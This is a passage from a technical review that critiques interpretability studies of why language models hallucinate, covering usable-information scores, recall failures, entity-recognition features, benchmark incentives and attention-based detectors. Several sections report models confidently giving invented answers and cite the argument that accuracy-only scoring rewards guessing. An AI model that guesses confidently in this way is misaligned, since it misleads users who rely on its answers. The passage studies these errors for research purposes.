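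Under each instruction, LI is lower for the unanswerable question, but the instruction changes LI much more than the question does. The right answer without instructions has an LI of −6.8, far below the −1.4 of the wrong answer under the open-ended prompt, so a threshold that works for one prompt would fail for another. In this table, the last layer separates right answers from wrong ones better than LI does. All four right answers have a last-layer value of at least 0.3, and both wrong ones have at most 0.2. Six cases are very weak evidence, but the pattern is odd in an example meant to show why the last layer is not enough.

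Across whole datasets, average LI rose as the instructions became more explicit, which Kim and colleagues interpret as growing confidence. The rise may instead come from how LI was averaged. Their notation for this experiment puts the instruction inside the text that LI scores, so the average per word seems to include the instruction's own words. Because those words are the same for every question, including them would pull all scores towards a common value and shrink the differences between questions, even if confidence did not change.

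The difference does shrink. Under the binary prompt, which produced the highest scores, the average was 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. With averages that close, LI could separate the two groups only if their scores were spread out in different ways.

Results on two further datasets, reported as accuracy, are just as uneven. On SQuAD, LI distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 74.8 per cent accuracy, a large improvement on the 51.8 per cent from a probe on the last layer. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, LI scored 55.9 per cent, barely above the probe's 55.2. Guessing would give 50 per cent on either dataset if the classes were balanced.

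### The score covers the question, not the answer

The main experiments test for answerability, not error. A model can answer an unanswerable question correctly by saying that it doesn't know, and it can get an answerable question wrong. The best evidence that LI is related to errors comes from QuAC, where Kim and colleagues grouped the questions by whether they were answerable and whether the model got them right. Among both answerable and unanswerable questions, the ones the model got right had a higher average LI than the ones it got wrong. This held for all three kinds of instruction, while the last layer alone showed no consistent pattern.

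That result deserves some weight because the comparison holds answerability fixed. But it is a difference between averages, and question difficulty could explain it. A question that is oddly worded or fits the passage badly will take more bits, and the model is also more likely to get it wrong. In a related analysis on CoQA, the researchers separated the questions the model had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly. LI distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in both groups, with only slight differences between the groups. LI therefore seems to track answerability more or less regardless of whether the model makes a mistake.

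The algorithm computes LI from only the context and the question, and in a left-to-right model the hidden states at those positions can't depend on an answer that comes later. If a model samples ten answers to one prompt, and six are right and four are wrong, all ten have the same LI. LI might estimate how risky a question is, but it can't identify which answers are wrong, so it can't explain the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations.

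LI also can't detect factual errors in answers to questions that come without a text. If the context is empty, both runs of the model are identical and LI is exactly 0 for every question. (Kim and colleagues do say that they are studying contextual hallucination.)

Even for contextual errors, the context can make a question easy to predict without making its answer easy to find. In the story in which France moves its government to Lyon, a question about the capital of France fits the context well, so its words should be easy to predict and LI should be high. If the model then answers "Paris" from memory, it has made a contextual error that we would not expect from the high LI.

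An unanswerable question can fit its passage just as well as an answerable one. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) give an example from SQuAD 2.0, which adds plausible-looking unanswerable questions to the dataset. The passage explains that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic. Nearly every important word of the question is in the passage. By this reasoning, LI should do badly on SQuAD, but SQuAD is where it did well. So the score must respond to more than shared vocabulary, perhaps to small mismatches between what a passage is about and what the question presupposes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

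### A fixed lens can produce negative values

Xu and colleagues define usable information using the best predictor in a family, chosen separately with and without the input. LI uses only one predictor per layer, the logit lens, which isn't fitted to the task. The lens cannot ignore what the context has done to a hidden state, so optional ignorance fails. As a result, LI can be negative on average as well as for single values, whereas usable information in the strict sense can never have a negative average.

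This affects what "deficiency" means. In the original theory, a value near zero means that even the best allowed predictor gains almost nothing from the input. A negative I(l) means only that the logit lens gave the question's words lower probabilities with the context than without it. The context may have changed the hidden state in a way that lowers those probabilities but helps later layers.

The problem is greatest in early layers, where the logit lens mostly returns nonsense. One possible reason, given in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that the residual stream at layer 2, for example, may hold low-level information about position in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 128,000 words has a loss of about 17 bits per word, and a confident wrong guess has a higher loss. When the loss is this high, adding a context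 can easily change it by several bits for reasons unrelated to the question.

The tuned lens should do better, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes its predictions at middle layers as better calibrated than the logit lens's. In early layers it falls back on frequent words, so its readings there would probably be similar with and without the context, giving values near zero instead of large negative ones. It would still not quite meet the theory's requirements, because it learns to imitate the model's final output rather than predict the actual words. A proper estimate would require training predictors at each layer on the words themselves, with and without contexts, and testing them on new questions.

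The empty context causes a separate difficulty, because removing the passage also moves the question to the very start of the text. Models treat the first position unusually, as Geva and colleagues found when they blocked attention to it. Part of I(l) may therefore reflect whether any text precedes the question. PVI deals with this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on empty inputs, but LI skips this step. A simple check would be to replace the empty string with an unrelated passage of the same length.

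### Why add up the layers?

Kim and colleagues argue that the last layer alone gives an incomplete picture. In their measurements, I(l) rose and fell with depth, and by layer 32 the effect of the instructions differed across datasets. They think that the middle layers play an important part in processing the context and that a disruption at any depth can have cumulative effects. They also report that the sum over all layers separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than any single layer does, and that leaving out the last layer makes the separation worse.

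These are reasonable grounds for looking at every layer. They don't justify a plain sum. Kim and colleagues describe LI as adding up the changes in information that occur within the layers, but I(l) isn't a change. It is a reading of the residual stream, which still contains most of what earlier layers wrote. The change at layer l is

d(l) = I(l) − I(l−1)

In models such as Llama 3, which build word order into the attention step, the embedding of a question word is the same with and without the context, so I(0) is 0. Adding up the changes therefore gives exactly the last layer's value:

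d(1) + d(2) + … + d(L) = I(L)

Adding up the readings gives a weighted sum in which early changes count most:

LI = L · d(1) + (L − 1) · d(2) + … + 1 · d(L)

In the three-layer example, the changes are −2, +1 and +2. They add up to +1, the value of the last layer, while the weighted sum is 3 × (−2) + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = −2. In a model with 32 layers, the change at the first layer counts 32 times and the change at the last layer once, so LI gives the most weight to the early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable.

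The total also depends on how early a saving appears and how many layers it stays readable for, so it is not an amount of information. Suppose the context starts to save 1 bit per word at layer 5 of 32 and nothing changes afterwards. LI is then 28 bits. If the same saving first appears at layer 30, LI is 3 bits, although the model's final predictions are identical and the context contributes just as much to them. The difference in timing might still be useful to know.

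Conditional usable information avoids the double counting. It measures how much one variable helps to predict Y when the predictor already has another variable, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains. For layer l, one could compare the best prediction from layer l−1 alone with the best prediction from both layers, l−1 and l. A layer that only passed on what it received would score 0.

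*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) trained a classifier on features from all layers to detect whether a model had relied on a supplied text or on its memory. Leaving out any one layer lowered the AUROC by at most 0.006. For one Qwen model, leaving out the layer that had worked best by itself raised the AUROC by 0.060. For this task, the layers appear to hold much the same evidence, and some appear to add noise.

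Despite these problems, LI can still be a useful detector, because it only has to rank questions in a helpful order. A sum over many noisy readings can do that even if the total has no clear meaning in bits. But the problems do undermine the inference from low LI that information was lost between the layers.

### Missing from the text or lost in the layers?

Besides proposing a detector, Kim and colleagues write that hallucination shows itself as a deficiency of usable information in transmission between layers. Their test case fits this claim badly. If a story doesn't mention whether the characters were excited, the answer isn't in the input, and a model that passed every detail perfectly between layers still wouldn't have it. The model's error is to answer when it should have declined, and explaining that error would require finding out why the model didn't act on the absence of the information.

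Hidden states often do contain a sign that the passage lacks the answer. Lavi and colleagues computed the difference between the average hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on unanswerable and answerable questions, and used this direction as a detector. For comparison, they trained a logistic classifier on the hidden states. The classifiers caught 81 and 82 per cent of unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. The models abstained on at most 65 per cent, even when instructed to abstain if the passage lacked the answer. So for at least some questions, the models answered although a simple classifier could tell from their hidden states that they shouldn't have, which looks like a failure to use information rather than a shortage of it.

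The same paper comes closest to a reply to LI. It cites a 2024 paper by Kim and others, apparently the LI paper, among methods that look promising but often fail to carry over to new datasets. But Lavi and colleagues didn't run LI, and no one seems to have independently replicated its results.

Lavi and colleagues' results can be roughly compared with those for LI. They report macro-F1, which averages a detector's performance on the two classes and is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced and the errors are similar in both. For Llama-3-8B, the classifier scored 83.6 on SQuAD 2.0 and 81.4 on Natural Questions, and the single direction scored 82.7 and 78.6. The figures for LI were 74.8 and 55.9. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Lavi and colleagues used labelled examples and the two papers may have built their test sets differently. Still, the hidden states contain a strong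 signal on Natural Questions, where LI was barely better than guessing. The best directions came from layers near the middle of the model, which supports the view that the last layer isn't the best one to use. Combining two directions from different layers brought no substantial gain, so there was little sign that a detector has to use every layer.

Labelling errors limit all these detectors. Lavi and colleagues examined cases that their method got wrong and found that the dataset's label was incorrect in 26 per cent of them.

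To test whether information is lost before an error, researchers have to score the answer. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for prompts whose context contradicts what the model learned in training. It also used the logit lens, but tracked the average log-probability of the right answer from layer to layer. This probability usually rose through a band of layers and then levelled off or fell. In the paper's illustration, the answer given in the context, "Google", was the top word at layer 26, but the model's final output was "Apple".

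A drop of this kind is a better candidate for an information deficiency, and it occurs near the top of the model, where the logit lens is more reliable. Adding up the layers would tend to hide it. If the right answer gained 3 bits at each of two middle layers and lost 1 bit at the last, the sum would be +5 bits even though the last layer had made the model's prediction worse.

Yuan and colleagues then multiplied the hidden state at one chosen layer by 5. In Llama2-7B, this raised the share of answers that matched the context from 54.3 to 75.0 per cent. In this version of the method, they chose the layer by trying the candidates on 500 validation questions and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the information curve being right, and it doesn't prove that the information had been lost above that layer.

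## Where does recall go wrong when a model states a false fact?

When a prompt contains no helpful text, the answer has to come from the model's weights. According to Geva and colleagues, in correct recall, early layers add related content to the subject's representation, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads there extract the answer. A false answer could mean that one of these steps failed, or that every step worked but the model had learned something false. Information flow here means a causal route, although one of the studies below classifies errors using a lens, which can only show what a layer contains.

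### Enrichment failures and extraction failures

Yu and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to sort factual errors by the step that failed. They tested Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on about 80,000 incomplete sentences, such as "The capital city of France is", each with a single right answer. They considered only capitalized next words, and dropped a prompt if the model's 50 most likely tokens included none. This left 32,000 to 51,000 prompts per model.

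For each error, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP at the subject's last word and recorded the right answer's best rank in the vocabulary across all layers. If the answer never reached the top 1 per cent (320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for the other two), they counted the error as an enrichment failure, meaning the model had not retrieved the fact. Otherwise, they counted it as an extraction failure, meaning the model had retrieved the fact but its attention heads had not selected it.

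| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Number of errors | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment failures | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

By this rule, Llama-2 had retrieved the right answer in more than three quarters of its errors, but the rule is generous because the answer needs to reach the top 1 per cent at only one layer. If ranks were random and independent, the answer would meet the rule in 28 per cent of cases in a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-2 or Pythia, and in 25 per cent of cases in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Real ranks are neither, so these chance rates are only a rough guide, but GPT-J's 32.7 per cent is not far above 25.

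A place in the top 320 also doesn't prove that the model linked the answer to this subject. There are about 200 countries, so if the MLPs respond to any city name by promoting country names, the right country will make the list along with most of the wrong ones. A good control would be to apply the same rule to a wrong answer of the same type and see how often it passes.

The lens can also bias the numbers in the other direction, because a fact it fails to detect is counted as missing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is only an approximation, especially in the early layers, where enrichment happens. They suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment failures because it lacks general knowledge. However, GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia, although not on exactly the same prompts, so the lens may work less well on GPT-J. I am therefore inclined to trust that both kinds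 of failure exist more than I trust the percentages.

### Testing the diagnosis by patching and retraining

Yu and colleagues tested their diagnosis with a form of patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's words and kept the noise samples that moved the model towards the right answer. They then copied the output of one component at a time between the original run and the noisy one, and measured the change in the ratio of the right and wrong answers' probabilities. The paper is inconsistent about which run received the patch. The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper-layer attention at the last position for extraction failures.

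Patching doesn't use the lens, so this is good evidence that the two groups of errors really differ, but it is weaker evidence that the model had stored the right answer. Suppose a model links a little-known French singer to Italy. If noise makes the singer's name unrecognisable, the model may give a common answer, such as "France", and be right by luck. Noise made the model prefer the right answer 55 per cent of the time for extraction failures and 14 per cent for enrichment failures. The researchers take this to mean that the model was close to the right answer when extraction failed, but some of the successes could be luck of this kind.

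In both groups, the subject's embedding was closer to that of the wrong answer than to that of the right one, so a strong competing answer may contribute to either kind of failure. The researchers write that models are less certain when enrichment fails, but the average entropy they report is lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76), which indicates more certainty.

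They then fine-tuned the models to repair both steps. Their training objective raised the right answer's probability in the lens readings of certain MLPs and widened its lead over the wrong answer in the readings of certain attention modules. They trained each model on questions it had got wrong and tested it on paraphrases of the same questions. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 got 47.6 per cent of the paraphrases right, compared with 41.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It still correctly answered 95.5 per cent of the questions it had originally got right, compared with 82.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Pythia and GPT-J gained about 9 percentage points on the paraphrases.

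These gains are useful, but they don't show that the models had already stored the right answers, because the training supplied those answers. The comparisons also didn't include training other layers with the same objective, which would have shown whether targeting the supposedly faulty components matters.

### False answers that follow the normal route

In a study published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Cheang and colleagues argue that many false answers come from recall that works normally, whereas Yu and colleagues assume that a false answer means a failed step. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model claiming that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text, so a model can associate them strongly and retrieve that association just as it would retrieve a fact. They call these errors associated hallucinations. In an unassociated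 hallucination, the answer hardly depends on the subject, as when a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

The experiments used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. Birthplaces were not included, so the Obama example is only an illustration. The researchers put the questions to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For every false answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed, from p to q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

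JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Here m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if p and q are the same and 1 bit if they have no words in common. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The researchers then intervened separately on the subject's hidden states, the attention to the subject and the hidden states at the last position. The same layers mattered in associated errors as in correct answers, but the effects were much weaker in unassociated errors. At layer 25, the hidden states at the last position pointed in quite different directions from one question to the next for both correct answers and associated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The average was about 0.5 for unassociated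 errors, probably because the wording that the questions share had more influence than the names.

Part of this result is circular. Associated errors are defined as those that change a lot when attention to the subject is blocked, so blocking it was bound to affect them strongly. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this but regard the other two interventions as independent confirmation. The intervention on the subject's hidden states is only partly independent, because those states can affect the answer only through attention. If blocking that attention changes the answer a lot, altering the hidden states usually will too.

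The result also depends on the threshold, which is an average, so many correct answers probably fall below it. An error could therefore depend on its subject as much as a typical correct answer does and still count as unassociated. With this threshold, 16 per cent of Llama's errors counted as associated, and a lower one would give a higher share.

A model can also base an answer on the subject's name without using any association it learned from text about that person. Asked for the father of someone called Kim, it may well guess another Kim, and blocking the name would change that guess completely. But surnames can't explain most of the associated errors, because obscure people have surnames too. Associated errors made up only 1 per cent of Llama's answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and 14 per cent for those with the most. The researchers infer that such errors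 may be a substantial part of what users encounter, since users often ask about well-known subjects. Even in the most-viewed group, unassociated errors were more than twice as common, at 34 per cent of answers.

### Why associated errors are hard to detect

If hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, a detector that uses them should catch unassociated errors and miss associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on several internal signals and also tested two simple scores, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. For Llama, the AUROC for telling errors from correct answers was as follows:

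| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral showed the same contrast. The labelling probably exaggerates it, because the researchers sorted the errors by how much they depended on the subject, and several of these signals reflect that dependence. An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so the last hidden state contains some sign that an associated answer is false.

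A second experiment tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions it would get wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused those that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28 and 29.5 per cent). When the researchers trained it to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind. The training made just one pass through the data, so a longer run might do better.

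### Familiar names and the choice to answer

Chat models often decline to answer when they have learned almost nothing about a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the mechanism behind these refusals in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the end of each name into features, and searched for features that were active for only one of the two groups.

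They found such features for both groups, and the best ones worked across all four types of name. A feature for known names responded to "Michael Jordan", while one for unknown names responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The clearest features appeared in the middle layers, from around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter version.

In the chat version of that model, adding the unknown-name feature to the hidden states made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly but could make the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, so these features may have a much smaller effect in normal use.

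Some of the heads that extract facts attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known. This could explain why the subject has so little influence on unassociated errors, although Cheang and colleagues did not look for these features.

A model can recognise a name but lack the answer to a question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues also compared the right and wrong answers that Gemma 2B, an older chat model, gave when it did not refuse. They found a feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73 before the answer began. In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

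Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that this model declines to answer by default. Some "can't answer" features seem to be active whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it had no information about anyone with that name. When researchers strengthened the features for familiar names and known answers, it named a sport, apparently at random. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make it decline a question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The graphs therefore probably show only part of the mechanism.

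Such a mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. This is good evidence that these features helped cause Claude to answer in this case. Its choice of paper looks like a plausible guess based on Karpathy's field.

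Models learn to decline to answer during fine-tuning. Without the chat format, Claude completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". Cheang and colleagues ran their main experiments on base models, which have not had this fine-tuning, so we should expect them to guess about unknown people.

There is little evidence from newer models. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, with weaker effects. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extended the work to several languages using the same small model and found shared features spread over layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this false answer. The features therefore seem to reflect whether the model has learned something about a name, true or false. No one seems to have published the same tests on a current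 frontier model.

### Errors that training makes likely

When a false answer follows the normal route, the fault lies in what the model learned or in what its training rewarded. But the same answer could also be an extraction failure. Suppose a model has stored links from Obama to both Honolulu and Chicago, and its attention heads extract "Chicago" when the model is asked for his birthplace. Cheang and colleagues' method would find a normal route, because the answer depends on the subject, while Yu and colleagues' method would find an extraction failure.

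Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain errors without considering layers at all. They compare generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose there are V valid statements and E false ones. A test contains equal shares of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training data, and false ones, drawn at random. Any language model can take this test by accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/E. If the model misjudges a share m of the test, then

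error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where the error rate is how often the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text that the model would accept and the share of its own output that it would accept.

An example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose the model accepts 10 per cent of the false statements and rejects 10 per cent of the valid ones, so m is 10 per cent. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 10 per cent of its output. If the model is well calibrated, about another 10 per cent of its output must be statements it rejects. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones can make up at most V/E of the total output, and nearly all the rest must be false. The total error rate is therefore about 20 per cent, twice m.

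For birthdays, V/E is small because every person has 364 wrong dates. δ should also be small after pretraining, since a model could otherwise reduce its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. The bound still allows a badly calibrated system to make no errors. One example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know".

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many those are with an idea from Alan Turing, that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this lower bound, where N is the number of training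 examples. The subtraction is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million, so the guarantee is weak for small datasets.

These results assume that the training data contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, from 2024, counted only statements in the source documents as facts, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia leaves out.

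The argument from rare facts fits unassociated errors well. These errors made up 94 per cent of Llama's answers about the least popular people, whose birthdays and parents probably appear seldom in training text. The Obama example is a poor fit because many documents give his birthplace. Kalai and colleagues mention other causes that might apply to it, such as false statements in the training data, but the theorem about rare facts doesn't cover them.

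### Tests that reward guessing

Fine-tuning could teach models to decline to answer more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

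*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers also tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

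One proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, a model that is 60 per cent sure should decline, because answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. It should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing improves scores under common scoring rules, but not that those rules made models guess. Showing that would require comparing models trained under different rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

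A penalty also works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. This is largely true for unassociated errors. In Llama, the probability of the answer separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86. For associated errors the AUROC was 0.49, so a model that declined to answer when this probability was low would withhold correct answers about as often as these errors.

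## Where does the flow break when the answer is already in the text?

Developers can supply facts that a model never learned by putting them in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant documents and places them next to the question. The tests in LI included unanswerable questions, but models also make contextual errors when the passage in the prompt contains the right answer.

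When a model gives a wrong answer even though the right one is in the passage, attention may be carrying too little of the passage's content to the position of the answer. Information flow here means this causal route. Most studies estimate the flow with a score and check whether the score is lower when the answer is wrong. But the score could also be lower because hard questions weaken the flow and separately lead to errors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to hold the question fixed or change the flow itself.

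### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested whether models look away from the passage when they hallucinate. For each attention head and each word the model writes, they take the average attention weight on a word of the prompt, a(context), and on a word of the answer so far, a(new):

lookback ratio = a(context) / (a(context) + a(new))

Suppose an attention head puts 0.6 of its attention on a prompt of 300 words and 0.4 on the 20 words the model has written so far. The average attention per word is 0.002 for the prompt and 0.02 for the written words. The ratio, which is the prompt average divided by the sum of the two averages, is therefore about 0.09. If the head spread its attention evenly over all 320 words, the ratio would be 0.5.

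Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each word has 1,024 lookback ratios, one per head. The researchers averaged these ratios over a stretch of text and trained a linear classifier to recognise hallucinated stretches. The model wrote 1,000 news summaries and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, and GPT-4o marked the errors. A classifier trained on the answers had an AUROC of 0.853 on the summaries, and one trained on the summaries had an AUROC of 0.820 on the answers. Classifiers that used the hidden states of layer 28 scored 0.836 and 0.847 respectively on the same tests, so attention weights alone did about as well as hidden states. When the researchers cut the text into windows of eight tokens, as a live detector would have to, the lookback classifier's AUROC fell to 0.66.

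These results only partly support the idea that the model attended too little to the prompt. In some heads, more attention to the prompt was a sign of a correct answer, but in others the sign was more attention to the model's own words. The 100 heads that showed the first pattern most strongly gave an AUROC of 0.754 on summaries, the 100 that showed the second most strongly gave 0.744, and the 100 most informative heads of either kind gave 0.828. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second group keeps the answer internally consistent. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found a similar pattern on factual questions, where certain heads attended strongly to the preceding word when the model was writing a correct word and much less when it was writing a wrong one.

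A high ratio doesn't prove that a head is using the passage, either. Many heads put much of their weight on an "attention sink", a position, such as the first, that attracts attention whatever word is there. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that sinks in the prompt reflect a collapse of attention rather than reliable use of the text. *AggTruth* (2025) points out that the ratio also counts attention to the question and the system prompt, although it describes the method as competitive on new tasks. In *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), the method had the lowest scores for finding individual hallucinated words in the output of Llama-3-8B. It had learned to label almost everything as correct and seemed to perform poorly on long passages.

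Chuang and colleagues also used their classifier to reduce errors. The model sampled eight continuations at a time, and the program kept the one the classifier scored best. On a second set of news articles, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. This doesn't test whether attention causes the errors, because the program only chooses among continuations the model has already written and never changes the attention weights. A classifier that compared the text with the article, without using attention, raised the share to 59.0 per cent, although its training set was about 700 times larger.

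### Copying heads and stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific fault: "copying heads", which mostly repeat the words they attend to, contribute too little from the passage, while MLPs in the later layers add too much stored knowledge.

They measure each part with a score. For a head's context score, they take the 10 per cent of passage tokens with the highest attention weights, average their final-layer hidden states to get a vector e, and compare e with the final-layer hidden state x at the word in the answer. For an MLP's knowledge score, they read the residual stream through the logit lens just before and just after the MLP adds its output:

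context score = cosine similarity of e and x

knowledge score = JS(reading before, reading after)

RAGTruth is a dataset in which people marked the hallucinations in answers, summaries and texts written from data. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was tested on it, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score for correct responses than for hallucinated ones. Hallucinated responses had higher knowledge scores in the later layers. A weighted combination of the two scores detected hallucinated responses with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.82 in three Llama models.

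These scores are doubtful measures of flow. An answer that departs from the passage tends to resemble it less, whatever the cause, so a low context score may reflect the error itself rather than what produced it. That would explain why the result was similar across nearly all heads, since x is the same for every head and only e differs. The knowledge score is ambiguous too, because a large change in the reading may come from the MLP processing the passage rather than recalling a fact.

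Another comparison in the paper suggests that difficulty plays a part. Sun and colleagues found that when the model could also answer a question without the passage, its responses had higher context scores and lower knowledge scores than its hallucinated responses. They take this as support for their account. But if the knowledge score measured reliance on stored knowledge, we might expect it to be high where the model has the answer stored. Easy questions may just produce high context scores, low knowledge scores and correct answers.

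The researchers also tested whether the content is lost before or after the heads read it. For hallucinated responses, they found the section of the passage that received the most attention and had GPT-4o judge whether it was the section the response conflicted with. It was in 77.5 per cent of cases, so they conclude that the model usually reads the right place and loses the content afterwards. This resembles the information that Karim and colleagues found to be "present but not used". However, there is no matching figure for correct responses. If it were also 77.5 per cent, failures of reading would have nothing to do with the errors, whereas if it were 99 per cent, they would be an important cause.

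The causal experiment replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplied the outputs of five late MLPs by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of correct responses much more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and MLPs did. This comparison is good evidence that correct responses depend on these components, but it doesn't show that they cause errors when the model runs unaltered.

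To show that a suspected fault causes a model's ordinary errors, researchers have to correct the fault and see whether those errors go away. Sun and colleagues tried this by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the MLPs whenever their detector gave a high score. GPT-4o tended to rate the new responses as more truthful, but the team compared them only with the unmodified model's responses, not with the results of changing other components. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) used a stronger design on five models that process both images and text. Switching off the heads that seemed to drive hallucination made it rarer, while switching off those that seemed to resist it made it more common. Switching off the same number of random heads changed little, so a general effect of removing heads could not explain these results.

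### What later work confirmed and revised

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that nobody had checked whether ReDeEP's scores track the model's use of the passage. They measure that use by running the model on the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and comparing the next-word probabilities. This is closer to a causal measure, because it changes what the model can read. They confirmed that their score was higher for answers written with documents than without them.

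Their results partly support ReDeEP. In Llama-2-13B, hallucinated responses tended to combine low use of the documents with a high score for stored knowledge. But the second score depends on how late in the stack the logit lens settles on the chosen word, and a difficult word could settle late for other reasons. When Yeh and colleagues reran ReDeEP on RAGTruth, it performed about as well as in the original paper, but on another dataset, HalluRAG, its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.79. The average entropy of the model's output, a measure of general uncertainty, did better on HalluRAG in all three models they tested, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.92.

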